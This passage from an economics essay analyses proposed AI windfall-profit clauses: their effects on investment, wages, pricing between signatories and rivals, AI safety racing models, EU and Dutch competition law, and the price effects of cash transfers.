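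O'Keefe and colleagues expected the cost of signing to rise as a windfall became more likely, so they treated the project as urgent. They also suggested that firms with a better chance of a windfall could promise a smaller share of it. This would make signing affordable for a leading developer, but the firms most likely to pay would then owe the smallest shares.

### Does the clause weaken innovation?

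A firm that must give away part of any windfall profits has less reason to pursue them. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly reply that windfalls are so unlikely that they make up very little of a firm's expected value. But in an endnote they point to contrary evidence from venture capital, where a few enormous successes provide much of the return.

Whether the reply is convincing depends on how much of an AI investment's value comes from a possible windfall. With a 3% chance of a windfall from 2036, the windfall makes up about 16% of Anthropic's value. If it made up the same share of a new model's payoff, a 20% marginal obligation would take about 3% of that payoff and stop only projects that were barely worthwhile. With a 10% chance, the clause would take more than a tenth of the payoff, and the reply would no longer be convincing.

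A windfall can also be the reward for taking a risk, even if it looks like rent. Suppose ten firms each spend $100 billion developing a model, and the one that succeeds will bring in $1.1 trillion a year later. Together they spend $1 trillion and get back $1.1 trillion, a normal return of 10%, but the winner reports a profit of $1 trillion. If every firm had promised to give away 20% of its profit, the winner would keep $900 billion of its revenue, and only about eight firms would find the race worth entering. Customers might then wait longer for the model or have fewer companies to buy from.

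Sharing the losses would fix this. The distributor would invest $20 billion in each of the ten firms and collect a fifth of the winner's $1.1 trillion, or $220 billion, a 10% return. But it would need $200 billion before any firm had made a windfall, and a charity still waiting for its first payment won't have that much.

O'Keefe and colleagues also reply that a signatory always keeps at least half of any extra profit. That is generous if the profit is rent, but a project that earns only the normal return needs all of its profit. They also expect firms to sign only when the goodwill outweighs the cost. Even if that is right, it doesn't restore the incentive to invest, because a signatory has the goodwill whether or not it builds another data centre.

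Supporters of windfall clauses also question whether less innovation would be so bad. They point out that AI can harm people who don't share in the profits, and that the public has paid for much of the basic research and the engineers' education. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may well accept these points, and might even see slower investment as a benefit. But slower investment would still leave customers paying more for AI than they otherwise would.

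### Do investors go elsewhere?

O'Keefe and colleagues were more worried that investors would prefer rivals that hadn't signed a windfall clause, and their remedy was to pay the distributor in shares. This worry seems overstated for a large company with publicly traded shares because a lower share price compensates new investors for the clause, just as it would compensate buyers of junior shares.

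In its listing, Anthropic sold shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, The Business Times reported. If a clause had taken 1.6% off the company's value, the price would have been about $81.70, and Anthropic would have had to sell 1.6% more shares to raise the same amount. Even in the case with a 10% chance from 2036, the price would have been about $78.60, still above the initial range. The company raised a record sum even though its final valuation was, according to EconoTimes, about $500 billion below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

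Some of Anthropic's investors also have reasons to invest that a windfall clause would hardly affect. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* that the cornerstone investors, who agree to buy shares before a listing, included Google, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. These companies make money when AI developers use more computing capacity, whether or not those developers ever earn a windfall.

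The objection is more serious for a young start-up, because nearly all of its value may lie in a small chance of enormous success. A clause could take a tenth or more of that value, and the founders might have to give up a much larger stake to raise the same money, or fail to raise it. Even at a large signatory, a lower share price does not make building the next data centre more attractive.

### Wages and hiring

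The usual explanation of how workers bear a tax on profit is that firms invest less, so workers have less equipment and therefore produce and earn less. Whether a windfall clause would affect workers this way depends on whether AI makes them more productive or replaces them, a distinction O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss when they consider AI's effects on jobs. If a lawyer gets through more cases with AI, a shortage of computing capacity could hold down the lawyer's pay. If AI would otherwise have replaced a translator, the same shortage could protect the translator's job for a while, although the translator, like everyone else, would pay more for AI. People who build and maintain data centres would probably lose from lower investment in either case.

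The signatory's staff could bear part of the cost much earlier by accepting lower pay. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the study of wages at socially responsible firms and another that found a 30% pay premium for executives in alcohol, gambling and tobacco.

Suppose a signatory has 5,000 employees who cost $1 million each, or $5 billion a year in total. At a 10% discount rate, a permanent pay cut of about 1.3% would cover the $649 million cost that O'Keefe and colleagues estimated. Some researchers would plausibly accept that to work for a firm they admired. But covering a cost of $24 billion would require cutting pay by almost half. Cheaper hiring might have paid for the clause in 2020, but at today's valuations it could cover only a small part of the cost.

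Employees who own shares would lose along with the other owners. If signing the clause lowered the share price by 1.6%, someone with $5 million of shares would be $80,000 poorer that day. Only new employees could ask for slightly more shares to make up the difference.

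## Competition between firms that pay and firms that do not

If only one of several AI firms signs a windfall clause and the payment is a share of its profit, the clause should not change the prices that it or its rivals charge. If the payment were instead a charge on each sale, the signatory would raise its price, accept a lower margin or do some of both, and its rivals would gain customers.

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar models, and each firm spends $2 to supply a unit. Each firm sells 70 units a day, minus 10 for every dollar of its own price, plus 5 for every dollar of the other's price. Both firms' prices settle at $6.

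| Who pays | A's price | B's price | A's sales | B's sales | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $6.00 | $6.00 | 40 | 40 | $160 | $160 |
| A gives away 20% of its profit | $6.00 | $6.00 | 40 | 40 | $128 | $160 |
| A pays $1 per unit | $6.53 | $6.13 | 35.3 | 41.3 | $125 | $171 |
| Both pay $1 per unit | $6.67 | $6.67 | 36.7 | 36.7 | $134 | $134 |

When only firm A pays the $1 charge, it passes about half of it on to customers and loses 12% of its sales. Firm B pays nothing but still raises its price by 13 cents, because A's higher price leads some customers to switch to B and makes B's existing customers less likely to leave. B's customers are about $5 a day worse off in total, and none of that money goes to a good cause.

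The result is more extreme if the two products are identical. Competition would then hold the price at $2 until A signed. With the charge, A can't sell below $3, so B can charge $2.99 and take the whole market. Customers pay $0.99 more, almost the full amount of the charge, but the distributor receives nothing because A sells nothing. If a third firm sold the same product and hadn't signed either, competition between it and B would bring the price back down to $2. So the effect of a lone signatory's charge on customers depends heavily on how many capable rivals haven't signed.

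The profit-based payment may not stay neutral, because it also takes part of the normal return. If it eventually added 25 cents to A's cost per unit, as in the earlier data centre example, A's price would rise by about 13 cents and B's by about 3 cents. If investors preferred firms that hadn't signed, that would also raise A's costs relative to B's.

### Cheap open-weight models

When several companies sell access to the same open-weight model, none of them can easily raise its price just because a signatory has. If B in the example were an open model that many companies sold for $6, A would raise its price to $6.50 in response to the $1 charge, and B's customers would still pay $6.

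Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85% (The Rundown AI, 2026, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead on two coding tests. The French company Mistral also released the weights of its largest model in late October (The Next Web, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

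A model like Ergo limits a signatory's price less when mistakes cost the customer more. Suppose an attempt at a task costs $1 with the better model and 10 cents with Ergo, and the two fail as often as they did on Amazon's test. If each failure wastes $10 of a programmer's time, the expected cost of a task is $2.50 with the better model and $3.60 with Ergo. If each failure wastes only $2, the expected cost is $1.30 with the better model and 80 cents with Ergo.

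In this example, customers choose the better model when a failure costs them more than $4.50. If its developer raised the price by 5%, that threshold would rise to $4.75, and only customers whose failure costs fall between the two figures would switch. The developer could lose few customers, or a great many if most of its work were close to the threshold. The threshold also moves over time, because the best open models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. If a signatory stopped releasing better models, even customers with expensive failures would soon have a cheap alternative.

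Open models would probably protect customers from higher prices least when a signatory owed large windfall payments. A signatory could hardly earn enough to reach the 20% bracket if an open model did nearly the same work for a tenth of the price. A firm that owes large payments is therefore likely to have some advantage that open models can't match, such as better quality, more computing capacity or customers who find it hard to leave.

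Developers that agreed to a voluntary charge on current sales would face this competition immediately. Companies that host open models wouldn't have agreed to the charge, and a business that runs an open model on its own computers makes no purchase to which it could apply. A developer already under pressure to cut its prices, as OpenAI was in July, might have to pay most of a $1 charge itself rather than pass it on to customers.

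### Racing for a smaller prize

Firms also compete to be first with a powerful new system, and a windfall clause changes what the winner gets. Bova and colleagues studied the effect of this change by adding a windfall clause to a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which firms can develop AI faster by taking less care.

Each firm has a capability, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each losing firm gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures rivalry. At *e* = 0, a firm doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it regards a rival's victory as being as bad as a disaster.

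Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least 0.2 lower. Winning is then worth at most *s* − 0.2 to the runner-up, and losing is worth 0.5*s*, so it accepts losing only if *s* is 0.4 or less. The leader can't raise *s* above 0.4 without losing the race, so the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety level is its capability lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

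Now suppose both firms have promised to give away a share τ of the prize. Write *d* for how bad a firm considers these donations, on a scale from 0 (as good as having the money itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The payoffs become

- winner: (1 − τ*d*) × *s*
- loser: [(1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*)] × *s*,

where *s* is the winner's safety level in both lines. The firms then behave as if their rivalry had fallen from *e* to

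*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

With a pledge of half the prize and *d* = 0.2, rivalry falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The leader can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72 without the runner-up wanting to overtake, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 28%. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it gives away half its prize, and the loser's rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

The pledge improves safety because losing is less bad for a firm when part of the winner's prize goes to something the firm also values. If firms place no value on the donations, *d* is 1, the fraction in the formula is also 1, and the pledge has no effect on safety, just as it has no effect on the prices such firms set.

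The effect also depends on the size of the pledge. A pledge of 9.8%, the average payment in the earlier $5 trillion example, would raise the leader's safety level only from 0.40 to 0.43. The large benefits that Bova and colleagues report would require much larger pledges than anyone has asked firms to make.

Their main two-firm result concerns a pledge of the whole prize, with *e* set at 0.5 and each firm's capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the average chance of disaster is 23%, and a firm that doesn't yet know its capability can expect a payoff of 0.58. With a full pledge, neither firm has reason to outrun the other, so both choose full safety and get 1 − *d*. Joining is therefore worthwhile if firms regard the donations as no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. With five firms, the race is more dangerous, so this limit rises to about 67%.

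A limit of 40% means that a firm would have to value a dollar of donations at around 60 cents of its own money. That seems plausible for some founders, but it seems a lot to expect of a pension fund that bought shares after the stock market listing.

Bova and colleagues also find that firms usually wouldn't want to leave the clause once they knew who was ahead. In the example with a lead of 0.2, even the leader would prefer some clause to none unless it thought the donations were more than 71% as bad as a disaster. But a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway has nothing to gain from signing.

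In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so the model doesn't cover a race between a signatory and firms that haven't signed. The same reasoning can be extended to that case. If only the leader had pledged half its prize, the runner-up would still be less concerned about losing, and the leader's safety level would rise from 0.4 to 0.57. A pledge by one firm might therefore improve safety, as long as its rival approved of how the money would be used.

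The model contains no prices or customers, and the prize is the same size whatever the firms do. If a clause did persuade developers to take more care, they might release new AI models later, and customers would keep paying for older ones in the meantime. The harm from this delay would be small compared with the benefit of avoiding a disaster.

### When managers choose the causes

Larks, the forum commenter who had earlier criticised the report's argument about taxes, argued the opposite in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023). Larks expects a winning firm's managers to end up deciding where the donations go. A chief executive who could direct trillions of dollars to favourite political and charitable causes would have more reason to win the race, and rivals who hated those causes would have more reason to stop the firm from winning.

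Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a firm, and a windfall clause requires the firm to give away half its profit. Without the clause, the executive's share is 10% of the profit. With it, the executive's share falls to 5%, but the executive also controls how the donated 50% is given away. An executive who values control over a dollar of donations at more than 10 cents is better off with the clause. For a hired manager who owned only 1% of the firm, the threshold would be one cent.

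This objection fits into the model of Bova and colleagues if the winner and loser can value the donations differently. In the example above, a pledge of half the prize raised the safety level from 0.4 to 0.72. If the winner still rates its own causes at 0.2 but the loser rates them at 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.33, below the 0.4 it would be without a clause. The clause makes the race more dangerous whenever the loser's rating is above 0.6. Either side of the disagreement can therefore be right, depending on who chooses the causes.

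One commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed paying a trust that the developer doesn't control. Larks answered that no firm seemed to have set one up, and that even if one did, its managers would have a lot of discretion over the trust's makeup. Larks also doubted that board oversight would help much, since founders often have extra votes or a board full of friends.

The worry seems reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI made their share pledges without first settling who would choose the beneficiaries. But it applies mainly when that choice is left open. Larks suggests naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm. One option Larks lists is equal cash payments to everyone in the world, which would give the winning firm very little control over the money, so the losing firms would have little to fear.

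### Joint promises and competition law

A firm that pays a charge on every sale would like its rivals to pay it too. In the two-firm example, A keeps $125 a day if it pays the $1 charge alone and $134 if B pays as well. The higher profit comes from customers, who can no longer avoid the charge by switching to B.

The firms might even do better than if they had donated the same amounts separately. When both pay the charge, each gives about $37 a day. If each had instead donated $37 from its ordinary profit of $160, it would have kept only $123. By agreeing on a charge per unit, the two firms make their customers pay for gifts that the owners would otherwise have funded. Customers lose about $51 a day, and the good cause receives $73.

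An agreement to give away 20% of profit doesn't have this effect. Both firms still charge $6, each keeps $128, and the owners pay for the whole donation.

European competition law makes roughly the same distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission says that agreements for social or environmental ends raise no concern if they don't adversely affect price, quantity, quality, choice or innovation. Agreements about companies' internal conduct, such as banning single-use plastics from their offices, are also generally fine. A promise to give profits away isn't among the Commission's examples, but it is much closer to these agreements than to an agreement on prices.

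A good cause doesn't excuse price fixing, however. According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines*, the guidelines treat an agreement to pass the cost of a sustainability standard on to customers as a restriction "by object". An authority can then condemn the agreement without proving that it raised prices. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) describes such agreements as the kind of disguised cartel that the Commission intends to punish harshly. AI developers that agreed to add a 10-cent donation to the price of every million tokens would clearly risk this treatment. If they agreed only to donate 10 cents per million tokens, and each set its own prices, an authority might need to examine the agreement's effects, which would still include higher prices.

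A Dutch case closely resembles the 10-cent donation. In 2001, after an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, several supermarket chains asked to charge shoppers an extra 10 cents per litre of milk to cover their higher purchasing costs. The Dutch competition authority refused, according to *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018).

#### Coal plants

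Two later Dutch cases show how an authority might weigh a good cause against a price increase. In 2013, energy companies planned to close five old coal plants early as part of a national energy agreement. The plants made up about 10% of the country's generating capacity. At the companies' request, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) examined the plan in an informal opinion, *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt met betrekking tot de voorgenomen afspraak*.

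ACM estimated that the closures would raise wholesale electricity prices by an average of 0.9% from 2016 to 2021, which would cost Dutch users €75 million a year. It valued the reduction in air pollution at about €30 million a year. It gave almost no credit for lower carbon dioxide emissions, because other companies in Europe could buy the unused emission permits and pollute instead. The industry's consultants argued that the government would also save €18 million a year in renewable energy subsidies, but users would still have been worse off.

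ACM publicly concluded that the deal broke Dutch competition rules. Critics complained that ACM had ignored the rest of the energy agreement. In ACM's reply, *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, a board member explained that the opinion was not a full social cost-benefit analysis and did not judge whether closing the plants was desirable for society.

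An agreed charge per token would face the same problem more severely. EU law allows a restrictive agreement if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. According to Bos and colleagues, the European Commission has said that the benefits must go to the people who use the product, and that benefits to society as a whole don't count. Dutch electricity users breathed the cleaner air themselves, whereas the people who received cash or medicine from a windfall distributor might never have bought tokens.

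#### The Chicken of Tomorrow

Dutch supermarkets, farmers and meat processors also agreed to replace ordinary chicken with the "Chicken of Tomorrow", which would grow more slowly and have slightly more space. The supermarkets sold 95% of the chicken meat that Dutch consumers bought, so shoppers who wanted cheaper, ordinary chicken would have had few other places to buy it. ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* concluded that removing ordinary chicken from the shelves restricted competition too much.

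ACM surveyed about 1,600 consumers, who chose between hypothetical packs of chicken with different prices and living conditions. Their answers implied that they would pay an extra €0.82 per kilo for the improvements. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?*, ACM put the extra cost at €1.46 per kilo and assumed that shoppers would pay all of it. The outcome depended on that assumption, because shoppers would have gained on average if supermarkets and their suppliers had passed on less than 56% of the cost.

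The same calculation could, in principle, justify an agreed charge on AI. In the two-firm example, customers lose $51 and a good cause receives $73, so the agreement would leave customers better off if they valued each donated dollar at more than about 70 cents. Few customers probably value donations that highly, and businesses are especially unlikely to.

The supermarkets had argued that none of them could afford to act first. ACM was unconvinced, because supermarkets already sold more expensive, animal-friendly chicken. Wolters Kluwer objects that those were niche products for people who cared less about price, while most shoppers bought the cheapest chicken. A supermarket that replaced its cheapest chicken alone might well have lost those shoppers.

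Even without the agreement, every Dutch supermarket chain had its own version of the Chicken of Tomorrow by July 2017, Bos and colleagues report. A later ACM study, *Welfare of today's chicken and that of the 'Chicken of Tomorrow'*, found that the chicken in Dutch supermarkets exceeded the planned standards. Campaigners had been naming and shaming chains that sold cheap chicken, which probably helped. Similar pressure might lead AI developers to sign windfall clauses one by one, but so far no developer has been shamed into signing one.

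#### Is a joint share of profit always safe?

An agreed share of profit should be much easier to defend, but some versions could still cause problems. If firms all owed money to the same distributor, they might have to reveal their expected profits, which competitors could use to infer each other's plans for prices and capacity. Each firm could avoid this by reporting only to an independent auditor. Larks also suggested that the windfall might go to investors in all AI firms, but noted that this would probably violate antitrust law.

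A windfall clause whose rates rise with profit could make it slightly easier for firms to keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two firms each make $1.2 trillion a year because neither wants to start a price war. If one cut its prices, it would make $2 trillion for a year, then $800 billion a year once the other responded. Without a clause, it would gain $800 billion once and lose $400 billion in every later year. If it had signed, it would keep only about $655 billion of the gain at today's thresholds, because much of the extra profit would fall in the 20% bracket, but it would still bear about $396 billion of each later loss. It would therefore have less reason to cut prices. This would matter only if both firms were close to a windfall, and a flat rate would remove the effect.

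The law also makes the design of Bova and colleagues harder to use. If a clause binds each firm only when all the others sign, no firm has to go first, but the clause is plainly an agreement between competitors. Separate promises would carry less legal risk, but one firm would have to go first. With a profit-based payment, that firm would give up some profit but would not lose customers, so the case for an industry-wide agreement is weaker than it was for chicken.

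### Would customers pay more for a good cause?

A signatory might recover part of its payment from customers who approve of the payment. The best evidence comes from eBay, where sellers can promise a share of an item's price to charity. Elfenbein and McManus (2010), in *A Greater Price for a Greater Good?*, compared these auctions with ordinary ones for nearly identical items. Their data covered 2,433 auctions, with a median price of $41.

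Buyers paid about 6% more on average when the seller donated some or all of the price to charity. The premium was 5% when the seller donated 10% of the price, and 7% when the seller donated all of it. With a 10% donation, an item that would otherwise sell for $100 would sell for about $105, and the seller would give away $10.50, so the premium would cover nearly half of the donation. If the seller donated the whole price, the premium would cover only a small part of the donation.

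In the two-firm example, a 5% premium is 30 cents. If A's customers were willing to pay that much more because of its promise, the effect on A would be the same as a 30-cent fall in its costs, and would cancel 30 cents of the $1 charge. Under a profit-based payment, A would raise its price to $6.14, sell slightly more, and keep $137 instead of $128. B would have to cut its price by 4 cents.

A windfall clause would probably not earn a firm a price premium near 5%. An eBay buyer knows that the sale will send money to a named charity within weeks, whereas buying tokens from a signatory today sends no money to anyone, because the firm owes nothing until its profits become enormous. Elfenbein and McManus mention that the retailer Target gives 5% of its pre-tax profits to charity, which is closer to a windfall clause, but they did not measure whether Target can charge more because of it.

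Buyers may also treat a donation as a sign that they can trust the seller. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, in *Reputation, Altruism, and the Benefits of Seller Charity in an Online Marketplace*, found that charity items on eBay were 6 to 14 percentage points more likely to sell and attracted top bids 2% to 6% higher. The effect was strongest for sellers without a long record on the site. A windfall promise might therefore help a little-known AI start-up more than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose customers already know how good their models are. But all sellers of charity items did better right after Hurricane Katrina, so some buyers evidently cared about the donations themselves when the need was on their minds. If AI had just put many people out of work, customers might value a signatory's promise more than they do now.

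Business customers have less reason to pay a premium. A purchasing manager who spends 5% more on tokens has to justify the expense by something other than personal satisfaction. An app maker that paid more for a signatory's model could recover the extra cost only if its customers knew which model the app used and cared about the signatory's promise. Most people who use an app for lawyers probably don't know which company's model it uses.

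Some businesses and public bodies consider a supplier's conduct when they buy, and a bank that wanted to look responsible might prefer a signatory if prices were equal. No study seems to have measured whether business buyers pay more for charity-linked software or computing, so this is guesswork. Any premium should benefit OpenAI, which has many ChatGPT subscribers, more than Anthropic. Anthropic would be more likely to win a contract that was otherwise tied.

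## What spending the money does to prices

A windfall payment can raise prices that have nothing to do with AI, because the owners of a hugely profitable firm would probably save most of the money, whereas poor people would spend most of it. Poor households in a Kenyan cash programme spent about 93% of what they received within 27 months. If shareholders would have spent 10% in that time (an invented figure), giving the $488 billion from the earlier worked example to poor households instead would add about $405 billion to household spending.

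Shareholders lend or invest the money they save, and some of it pays for chips, factories and power stations. Giving that money to poor households instead may therefore change what the money buys more than it changes total spending. Demand shifts from machinery towards food and housing, and prices rise most where supply can't grow.

Suppose a city has no room for new homes, and its tenants would spend $30 of any extra $100 a month on a better flat. If nearly every tenant gets $100, they bid against each other for the same flats. Rents rise by about $30, so landlords end up with almost a third of the money and nobody lives anywhere better. The few tenants who got nothing pay the higher rent too.

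For the world as a whole, $488 billion is a small sum, about 0.18% of output in the example's $268 trillion economy. But it could give $1,000 to 488 million households every year. Larks's suggestion of equal payments to everyone would give each person about $49 if the world had 10 billion people by then. That is 0.1% of an average income of $49,000, and 10% of an average income of $490.

### Cash in poor villages

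The Kenyan programme provides the best evidence on how a large inflow of cash affects a poor area. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied 653 villages, some of which they randomly chose to receive money. In those villages, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof, reaching more than 10,500 households. At the programme's peak, the payments equalled over 15% of the villages' annual output.

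Prices rose by 0.1% on average. Even in the months when the most money arrived, the estimated rise was 0.4%, and the data rule out a rise much above 1%. A year and a half after the payments began, neighbours who received nothing were spending 13% more, mainly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar given out seems to have raised local output by about $2.50, although that estimate has a wide margin of error.

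Egger and colleagues suspect that prices stayed so low because local businesses had time to spare. The average non-farm business saw 1.9 customers an hour, and a miller who is waiting for customers can grind more grain without charging more. Imports can't be the main reason, because about four-fifths of the spending went to things that people in the area had produced. Land, whose supply is fixed, may have behaved differently. Residents' estimates of its price rose by 9% to 14%, but these estimates are noisy, and land rents showed no clear change.

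(One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly. The price data are extensive, however, with more than 320,000 quotes for 70 products.)

A windfall distributor might not get the same result everywhere. The programme was a one-off, and it was so small relative to Kenya's economy that the central bank had no reason to react. Yearly payments to a whole country might use up the spare time of its millers and shopkeepers, though they would also give businesses a reason to expand.

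Spending seems most likely to raise prices in remote places. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) studied about 200 Mexican villages. Depending on the village, the government gave poor families cash, monthly boxes of food, or nothing. Cash had no detectable effect on prices on average. But in the less developed villages, where it raised total income by about 10%, food prices rose by 1.5%. These villages had weaker links to outside markets and less competition between shops.

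An equal worldwide payment of $49 would raise income by the same 10% in a village where people earned $490 a year. If food prices again rose by 1.5%, a family that spent 60% of its income on food would lose about 9% of its payment to higher prices but would still be much better off.

The boxes of food, by contrast, cut the prices of the foods they contained by 3.7%, because they brought extra supply into the village, although they also left families with more to spend. In the less developed villages, choosing boxes over cash gave shoppers an extra benefit worth about 14% of the transfer, at the expense of people who sold food. The estimates for these villages are imprecise, but a distributor working in remote places might do well to spend part of its money on bringing in goods or improving roads.

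Cash payments can seriously harm people who don't receive them. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) found that a cash programme in the Philippines raised the price of perishable foods in some markets. Among children whose families didn't qualify, stunting (being too short for one's age, usually because of poor nutrition) rose by 11 percentage points, or about a third. The effects were larger in remote villages and lasted at least two and a half years.

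*Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that egg prices rose by 6% to 8% in Philippine villages where nearly every household received cash transfers, while rice and sugar prices did not rise. Eggs are harder to bring in from far away than rice or sugar. Paying everyone would at least ensure that nobody faced the higher prices without receiving the cash.

### Alaska and the pandemic

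Evidence from rich countries is weaker. Alaska's oil dividend dates from 1982, and Jones and Marinescu put the total at about 7% of the state's labour income. They tried to compare Alaska's prices with those of a weighted mix of other states whose prices had moved similarly before 1982. But no mix matched Alaska well, probably because inflation was so unusual in those years. The estimates suggest higher prices, but their margins of error are so wide that they are weak evidence. A student thesis, *Price Effects of Universal Basic Income*, used the same method for Anchorage and found no meaningful difference.

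The pandemic was a much larger but messy test. US relief measures in 2020 and 2021 came to about 11% of a year's output, and most of the money went to households. *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Jordà, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares the United States with nine other rich countries, some of which gave households much less. It estimates that the support had added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021, but warns that this figure is very uncertain. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated 2.6 points, according to Reason's *COVID Stimulus Spending Played 'Sizable Role' in Inflation*. They also found that one country's stimulus was linked to inflation in others.

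A more recent paper, *Are Fiscal Transfers Inflationary?* (Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin, 2026), uses data going back to 1953 to separate the unexpected payments from those the government normally makes in a recession. It estimates that the unexpected payments raised the price level by about 5% by the end of 2021, less than supply problems did over the whole episode. It also estimates that output per person would have fallen by more than 20% without the payments.

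Dividing the 5% by the 11% gives a crude rule that payments worth 1% of output raise prices by a little under half a percent. By that rule, a windfall payment of 0.18% of world output would raise prices by less than 0.1%. If all the money went to Americans, who produce about a quarter of world output, US prices would rise by about 0.3%. These figures are probably too high, because the US government borrowed the relief money, while a windfall payment takes money from shareholders who would have spent or invested it.

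A payment that stayed the same size every year would also raise the price level only once, rather than adding to inflation every year. Central banks could offset even that rise by keeping interest rates slightly higher. Arias and colleagues calculate that payments as large as the pandemic's would have raised prices less during the 2007–2009 recession, because interest rates would have risen more in response.

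So general inflation isn't a good reason to oppose a windfall clause of this size. The price effects worth worrying about are local, in housing and in isolated food markets.

### Cash, a fund or AI credits

A distributor could soften these effects by saving the money and spending only the returns. Suppose it adds $488 billion every year to a fund that earns 5% a year, and pays out only those earnings. The yearly payout starts at about $24 billion and takes 20 years to reach $488 billion, which gives builders and farmers time to expand. However, people who have just lost their jobs to AI can't wait 20 years for the full payout.

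A fund does not guarantee steady payments either. Between 1984 and 2015, Alaska's dividend generally followed a formula based on five years of returns, yet it ranged from $331 to $2,072. More than 600,000 Alaskans got $1,000 each in 2025, the smallest dividend ever after adjusting for inflation, according to Alaska Public Media's *4 graphics that chart the purchasing power of your PFD* (2025). OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would invest across the AI economy, according to Fortune (2026), so its payments could fall when AI companies were doing badly.

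TechSpot reports that Sam Altman, who ran a basic income trial that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, now thinks "universal basic compute" could replace such payments. In a podcast interview quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, Altman said everyone would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute" to use, resell or donate.

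The effect on AI prices depends on whether people receive a fixed amount of computing time or money they can spend only on AI. Cunha and colleagues draw the same distinction for food. A voucher raises demand for food without adding supply, while a box of food adds supply.

Suppose a distributor hands out $90 a day in vouchers for the example firm's service, all to people who would not otherwise buy it.

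- If the firm has plenty of capacity, its best price rises from $7 to $7.17. Its profit rises by $65, so most of the $90 goes back to it.
- If it has capacity for only 40 units, the price rises from $8 to $9. Voucher holders get 10 units, which leaves 30 for everyone else. The firm's profit rises by $40, and its other customers are $35 worse off.

If the firm itself had paid the distributor the $90, it would have gotten back 44% to 72% of its gift. It would have gotten back far less by giving recipients cash, because they would have spent most of it on other things.

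Suppose the firm gives people 10 units of computing time that they can resell. If the firm has plenty of capacity, it competes with the people selling their units, and its most profitable price falls from $7 to $6.50. If it has capacity for only 40 units, it has 30 left to sell, the price stays at $8, and the gift works almost exactly like $80 in cash. So Altman's version, which allows resale, seems much better for other customers than vouchers would be.

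Evidence on vouchers comes mainly from American food stamps and is mixed. In the studies that Jones and Marinescu review, sales at a Nevada supermarket chain were 32% higher in the week when benefits arrived, while prices were only 3% higher. A study with national data found no significant effect. Of two studies of increases in benefits, one found that prices fell slightly and the other that they rose a lot. When computing capacity is short, AI credits could easily raise prices more than food stamps do, because supermarkets rarely run out of food.

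A contract that let signatories pay in credits would also need a rule for valuing them. If a firm owes $70 and hands over 10 units at its list price of $7 each, supplying them costs it only $20, as long as it has spare capacity and loses no sales. OpenAI spends about 61 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue, so a $100 credit might cost it $61. Valuing credits at cost instead of list price would remove this discount.

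Another objection, from the newsletter writer Weeks, is political. He argues that private schemes of this kind could leave people dependent on companies, and that real redistribution requires laws and progressive taxes. The risk of dependence seems especially high with credits for a single developer's models, since the developer could later change what the credits buy.

### When the profits go abroad

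Most countries will buy much of their AI from foreign companies, so the profits will go abroad. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows that a country can end up worse off as a result, even though AI makes its businesses more efficient.

In the paper's main model, a foreign monopolist charges local firms for each use of its AI and can also charge each firm a flat fee for access. Firms that adopt the AI no longer need less-skilled workers, who crowd into the rest of the economy and push down their own pay. The country's welfare then depends on how much cheaper production becomes, how many firms can afford to stay in business (which determines how much variety customers get), and how national income changes.

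Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that cheaper production makes a country 5% better off, the loss of variety makes it 2% worse off, and its national income falls by 5%. Multiplying 1.05 by 0.98 and 0.95 gives about 0.98, so the country is roughly 2% worse off than it was without AI. Payments worth a little over 2% of its original income would return it to where it started.

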